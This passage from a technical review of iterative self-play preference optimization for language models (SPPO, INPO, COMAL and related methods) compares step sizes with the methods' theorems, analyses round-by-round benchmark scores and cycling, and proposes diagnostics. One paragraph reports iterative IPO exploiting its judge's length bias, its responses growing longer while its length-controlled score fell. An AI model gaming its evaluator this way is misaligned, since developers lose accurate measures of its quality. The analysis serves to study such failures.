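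| COMAL | 2026 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | average of two reward models | 18 | 500, then 10 | 0.0007, then 0.033 |
| COMAL | 2026 | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | average of two reward models | 18 | 500 | 0.0007 |
| COMAL | 2026 | Qwen2-1.5B, fine-tuned | pairwise model | 42 | 500, then 100 | 0.0007, then 0.003 |

The rerun of INPO is the one by Nan and colleagues. Huang and colleagues also stopped after three rounds in 2026.

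The rows are not fully comparable. An SPPO round generates responses to about 20,000 prompts once and then trains on them. A COMAL round does the same with 10,000 prompts, while an MPO round makes many updates, each on fresh responses. MPO's penalty is also weaker than its listed weight suggests, because Wang and colleagues count the preference as a reward at every token. In the Gemma run, with a discount factor of 0.95, an early token's total reward can reach 20 times the preference.

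### The settings compared with the theorems

SPPO's theorem covers the average of all policies and requires a step size of order 1/√T. The earlier calculation for the average iterate supplies the constants. If training starts from a reference policy instead of the uniform one, the gap after T rounds is at most

2D/(ηT) + η/4, with D = log(1/π_ref(y)),

where y is the best response to the average policy. At SPPO's η of 1,000, the second term alone is 250, although a gap can never exceed 1. A theorem stated only up to constants allows any multiple of 1/√T, so this step size does not formally violate it. The multiple reappears in the bound, however, and makes it useless.

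Reducing the bound to 0.1 requires η = 0.2 and 200D rounds. That is 220 rounds for three equally likely responses, and 20,000 rounds if y starts with a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰. Eighteen rounds took Liu and colleagues about 100 hours on eight GPUs. At that pace, 220 rounds would take seven weeks and 20,000 would take nearly 13 years.

INPO has a last-iterate theorem, but it does not cover the published run either. At η = 200, the inequality that Zhang and colleagues prove bounds the KL distance to the regularized equilibrium after each round by 2/3 of the previous distance plus 320,000 nats. The distance is at most 300 nats before training starts, so the bound does not show that any number of rounds brings the policy closer. Even with exact tabular updates, these settings would make the policy spiral away from the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference whenever each response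 beats the next more than about 50.6 percent of the time.

These calculations assume that every round reaches its target, which is doubtful. If a response wins 60 percent of its comparisons, SPPO's target makes it e¹⁰⁰ times as likely. Wu and colleagues train at a learning rate of 5·10⁻⁷ and carry forward the model from the first epoch of each round, which probably moves the policy only part of the way to the target. Therefore, η does not determine how far around a cycle three rounds would move a policy.

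### Scores after each round

In the next table, AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4-Turbo. Wu and colleagues trained the iterative DPO and iterative IPO baselines on the same prompts as SPPO, with the same judge.

| Run and measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 22.9% | 31.7% | 35.2% | 38.8% | |
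| SPPO, Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 12.6% | 18.7% | 20.4% | 23.3% | |
| SPPO, Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 7.51 | 7.21 | 7.49 | 7.59 | |
| Iterative DPO, Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 17.1% | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | |
| Iterative IPO, Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 17.1% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | |
| INPO, Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 16.0% | | | 42.6% | |
| MPO, Gemma-2B, GPT-4o prefers it to the starting model | | 51.8% | 69.9% | 79.5% | |
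| MPO, Llama-3-8B, Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 33.16 | 33.75 | 33.72 | 33.84 | 33.95 |

The first round brings the largest gain in most of these runs, but the later gains are too uncertain to give a convergence rate. In the AlpacaEval results given earlier, SPPO's second and third rounds add 3.4 and 3.6 points on Llama, and 2.1 and 1.6 points on Mistral. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so these gains are compatible with steady improvement, rapid slowing or anything in between. MPO's GPT-4o results are based on even less data. Every percentage matches a whole number out of 83, so the test probably had 83 questions, and the last gain comes from eight of them.

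Algorithms with the same theory can also perform differently over successive rounds. Liu and colleagues point out that iterative IPO with exact updates is multiplicative weights, the rule that SPPO approximates. Yet on Mistral, SPPO's AlpacaEval score rises to 28.5 percent, while iterative IPO's falls to 20.1 percent.

Other results suggest that the total gain depends heavily on the starting point. Zhang and colleagues also ran INPO from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which earlier preference training had already improved. That run gained 17.0 points on AlpacaEval and finished at 41.8 percent, while the run from the supervised model gained 26.6 points and finished at 42.6 percent. They also tested INPO without the KL penalty. Removing the penalty turns INPO into multiplicative weights and eliminates its last-iterate guarantee. The AlpacaEval score fell by one point with the pairwise judge and 2.2 points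 with the reward-model judge, and Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores dropped slightly with both. The penalty may therefore help a little, but losing the guarantee made no large difference over three rounds.

SPPO's scores also changed little when the update was less accurate. Wu and colleagues repeated the Mistral run, estimating win rates from two responses instead of five. With two, the estimate for the better response cannot exceed 75 percent, because half of it comes from comparing the response with itself. The AlpacaEval scores over the three rounds were 23.9, 26.9 and 28.3 percent, each within a percentage point of the original run.

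One of their tests roughly indicates how far SPPO was from equilibrium. For each benchmark prompt, the model generated 16 responses and PairRM picked the best. At an equilibrium of the unpenalized game, every response the policy gives has zero margin against the policy, so picking by margin should bring no systematic gain. Picking with PairRM raised the AlpacaEval score by 5.3 points for the starting model, and by 3.9, 4.3 and 3.6 points after rounds 1, 2 and 3. Wu and colleagues take the remaining gain as a sign that training has not over-optimized PairRM. It also suggests that the policy had not reached PairRM's equilibrium and was barely closer after round 3 than after round 1.

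### A policy in orbit also improves for three rounds

Wu and colleagues used PairRM to compare all their checkpoints with one another. For SPPO, iterative DPO and iterative IPO, newer checkpoints beat older ones. Multiplicative weights always produces a policy that beats its predecessor, because each update shifts probability toward responses that do well against the current policy πₜ, so the average margin against πₜ can only rise from zero. This holds for every step size and preference matrix, including those where the policy spirals away from equilibrium, so a newer checkpoint's win over an older one does not establish progress toward equilibrium.

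The table below continues the first rock-paper-scissors example, with a = 1/2, η = 1 and a starting policy of 50 percent rock, 25 percent scissors and 25 percent paper. The three middle columns give the policy's win rate against different opponents.

| Round | Starting policy | Uniform policy | Previous round | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50% | | 0.25 |
| 3 | 52.4% | 50% | 51.0% | 0.27 |
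| 7 | 54.3% | 50% | 51.2% | 0.28 |
| 12 | 49.6% | 50% | 51.8% | 0.28 |
| 17 | 44.2% | 50% | 51.8% | 0.46 |
| 24 | 49.7% | 50% | 52.2% | 0.51 |

A developer who stopped after three rounds would see the win rate against the starting policy rise in every round. The win rate peaks at round 7, after about a quarter-turn, and then falls below 50 percent. By round 24 the policy has completed one turn and roughly ties with the starting policy, but its duality gap has doubled.

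In rock-paper-scissors, every policy scores 50 percent against the uniform policy, so scores against it cannot show any of this. More generally, the win rate of a policy π against a fixed opponent q is 1/2 + Σ π(y)(Aq)(y), and the policy can change without changing this sum. A flat score on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard therefore doesn't show whether the policy has stopped moving or is still circling.

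### Runs of 18 and 42 rounds

Liu and colleagues ran the longest experiments in the table. For the two 18-round runs, they divided 60,000 prompts into six parts and used one part per round, so each prompt was used three times. They compared COMAL, which replaced the reference policy every six rounds, with INPO, which kept it fixed, and iterative IPO, which replaced it every round. They scored the results on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts with the same judge they used for training.

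On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, INPO and iterative IPO deteriorated sharply at round 7. Exploiting the judge's errors cannot explain this, because the judge that supplied the training preferences also recorded the decline. Cyclic preferences cannot explain it either. The judge averages the preference probabilities of two reward models. Let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which y outscores y′ under each. The judge then prefers y when

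σ(d₁) + σ(d₂) > 1.

Since 1 − σ(d₂) = σ(−d₂), this is equivalent to d₁ + d₂ > 0. The judge therefore prefers whichever response has the higher total score, which puts all responses in a single order. Liu and colleagues chose this mixture to imitate disagreement among annotators, but it cannot produce a cycle, which would need at least three reward models or unequal weights.

So the equilibrium for each prompt is to always give the top-scoring response. With exact tabular updates and small steps, even multiplicative weights would converge to it. COMAL's theorem does not apply, because it requires an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability.

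The decline may have come from overfitting, since round 7 was the first to reuse prompts. The steps may also have been too large, since the runs became stable when Liu and colleagues reduced η from 500 to 10. Qwen2.5-7B reused the same prompts at η = 500 without deteriorating, so neither factor was sufficient by itself. Liu and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-8B-Instruct was more delicate because of its extensive earlier training.

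COMAL avoided the decline, but after round 6 it both replaced the reference and reduced the step size η from 500 to 10. INPO and iterative IPO used one step size throughout, either 500 or 10. A run of INPO that switched from 500 to 10 after round 6 would show how much of COMAL's advantage came from the step size.

The Qwen2.5 comparison is cleaner because η stayed at 500 for all the methods. With the training judge, COMAL beat iterative IPO on 56.9 percent of prompts and INPO on 57.9 percent, both about four standard errors above a tie. With GPT-4 as judge, COMAL no longer led iterative IPO, scoring 42.2 percent on AlpacaEval and 63.0 percent on Arena-Hard, compared with 42.9 and 64.5 percent for iterative IPO.

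The 42-round run used a smaller model and a pairwise judge that can represent cyclic preferences. Iterative IPO improved fastest at first, then fell behind after round 6 as its responses grew rapidly longer. INPO started to decline after round 30. COMAL replaced the reference and reduced η after round 12, and kept improving until about round 36.

The next table compares the best and last checkpoints of the INPO and COMAL runs by their win rates against three fixed models, again according to the training judge:

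| Method | Supervised model, best | Last | DPO model, best | Last | IPO model, best | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO, η = 500 | 73.7% | 68.6% | 66.2% | 61.1% | 66.5% | 59.9% |
| INPO, η = 100 | 77.0% | 70.4% | 69.8% | 63.0% | 67.8% | 61.6% |
| COMAL | 74.5% | 74.5% | 70.6% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 65.1% |

Part of each drop may come from selecting the best checkpoint. If 42 equally good checkpoints had independent sampling errors, the best score would exceed the average by about 2.2 standard errors, or about 3.5 points here. That would be enough to account for most or all of COMAL's drop but not INPO's.

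The nine-round replication of SPPO in *RSPO* also declined after round 3, the last round of the original run.

### Rankings change with the opponent

A fixed opponent can also put methods in the wrong order. The following results from Liu and colleagues compare the five methods they trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first with the starting model and then with COMAL:

| Method | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against COMAL |
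|---|---|---|
| Iterative IPO | 94.2% | 39.8% |
| IPO | 93.0% | 21.6% |
| INPO | 92.9% | 35.8% |
| DPO | 92.4% | 21.4% |
| COMAL | 90.4% | 50.0% |

COMAL comes last in the first column, yet it beats every other method directly. The judge's preferences contain no cycles, so a cycle does not explain this. The percentages imply that COMAL lost to the starting model on 77 of the 805 prompts, while iterative IPO lost on 47. COMAL may therefore have improved on most prompts and become worse on a few. Scores in the first column are also close to the maximum, which makes it hard to distinguish good methods from better ones.

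Direct comparisons avoid this problem. In Tiapkin and colleagues' Gemma-3-4B run, Nash Prox won 53.4 percent of its comparisons with Online DPO and, as mentioned earlier, 56.3 percent of those with Online IPO. Both leads exceed the margin of error, but the lead over Online DPO does so by less.

On the language model, Online DPO did better against Nash Prox than Online IPO did, which is surprising because Online DPO diverged in the simulations that Tiapkin and colleagues ran with neural policies. The preferences in this run may contain few strong cycles, or the run may have ended before instability could reduce performance much. A win rate between final models is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

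The pairwise results for Nash Prox and EGPO rank the methods without a cycle, as does each of Liu and colleagues' three sets of pairwise results. All these comparisons are between final or selected checkpoints from different methods, so a single method's policy could still have circled during training.

### What could cause a dip or a plateau?

Some of the changes between rounds may be sampling error. On 805 prompts, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of up to 2.5 points, or less if the two checkpoints tend to win on the same prompts. In the runs by Wu and colleagues, iterative DPO's win rate fell from 24.2 to 22.3 percent, which is within this range. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so SPPO's first-round drop from 7.51 to 7.21 may also be noise. Wu and colleagues say they are unsure what caused it.

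Iterative IPO provides stronger evidence of judge exploitation. Between its first and third rounds, its length-controlled score fell from 23.8 to 20.1 percent while its average response grew from 1,693 to 2,760 characters. When judged by PairRM, however, the newer checkpoints beat the older ones, and the third also beat SPPO's third checkpoint. Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's preference for long responses. A rotating policy would also beat its predecessors while scoring worse against a fixed opponent, but rotation alone would not explain the longer responses.

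The main explanations lead to different predictions:

| Observation | Explanation | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Dip | sampling error | The dip disappears with more prompts or another seed. |
| Dip | overfitting | The policy declines on new prompts but not on training prompts. |
| Dip | judge exploitation | The score rises under the training judge and falls under people or another judge. |
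| Dip | oscillation | An older checkpoint beats the current one under the training judge. |
| Plateau | equilibrium | New opponents cannot beat the policy under the training judge. |
| Plateau | KL penalty | Training resumes when β is reduced. |
| Plateau | learning-rate decay | Training resumes when the learning rate is raised. |
| Plateau | collapse | Entropy is close to zero. |
| Plateau | oscillation | Checkpoints differ even though their scores against the fixed opponent agree. |

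Many training schedules lower the learning rate, as INPO and COMAL do over each round or run. Wang and colleagues also lower MPO's step size η toward zero, which steadily strengthens the penalty for leaving the previous policy. Either change slows the policy down whether or not it is near equilibrium.

The schedule for replacing the reference can have a similar effect. In the EGPO experiment, MPO's score plateaued, then jumped just after the sixth epoch. A developer who stopped training at that epoch might have mistaken the plateau for convergence.

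The KL penalty should produce a more specific pattern, because the equilibrium equation relates each response's log-ratio to its margin. A researcher could sample several responses per prompt, estimate their margins and plot the log-ratios against the margins. If the penalty has stopped training at this equilibrium, the points for each prompt should lie close to a line with slope 1/β.

### Measurements that separate the explanations

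**Comparing every pair of checkpoints** can reveal an orbit. In the rock-paper-scissors example, round 8 beats round 0 54.1 percent of the time, round 16 beats round 8 57.1 percent of the time, and round 0 beats round 16 55.4 percent of the time. Each result would be more than two standard errors above 50 percent if the judge compared the checkpoints on 805 prompts. For an 18-round run and its starting model, comparing every pair takes about 138,000 verdicts but only about 15,000 responses, because each response can be reused in many comparisons.

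Comparing checkpoints can reveal a cycle only if they are far enough apart. Matches between neighbouring rounds show only that each policy beats the one before it. In this example, comparisons among the first three rounds cannot reveal the cycle either, because the policy has completed too little of it.

Checkpoints can beat each other in a cycle even when preferences between individual responses are not cyclic. Suppose nine responses are numbered 1 to 9, and the higher number always wins. One policy chooses equally among 2, 4 and 9, another among 1, 6 and 8, and a third among 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. A policy that always answers 9 beats all three and is the equilibrium. To find out whether the preference matrix has cycles, researchers also need to compare individual responses to the same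 prompt.

**Training an opponent to beat the final policy** gives a lower bound on the policy's duality gap. A researcher freezes the final policy and trains a second model to win as many comparisons against it as possible. Because the final policy is frozen, this is an ordinary reward-maximization problem. If the second model wins with probability w, the gap is at least 2w − 1, so a 65 percent win rate means a gap of at least 0.3.

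Training a second model to beat the policy is a more demanding test than comparing the policy with other methods. An equilibrium policy must win at least half the time, on average, against every opponent, and Liu and colleagues used no opponents trained specifically against COMAL. A failure to beat the policy is weaker evidence than a success, because the second model may have trained badly. Repeating the training from several starting models and with more compute would make a failure more convincing. If the second model succeeds, a second judge or human raters should check the result, because it may have exploited the training judge.

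**Entropy** is easy to record and reveals a collapse. An outward spiral can also reduce it, though more slowly at first. In the example above, entropy falls from 1.04 to 0.84 over the first turn. For language models, researchers should report the entropy per token as well as the total for the response, because a model that writes longer answers can have a higher total even as it becomes more certain of each token.

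Training with several seeds shows which changes are repeatable. The spread across Nan and colleagues' repeated runs is about 2 points, similar to many of the gains between rounds in single runs. The separate curves matter as well as their average, because runs that cycle at slightly different speeds eventually fall out of step, and their average can then look flat even though no individual policy has settled.
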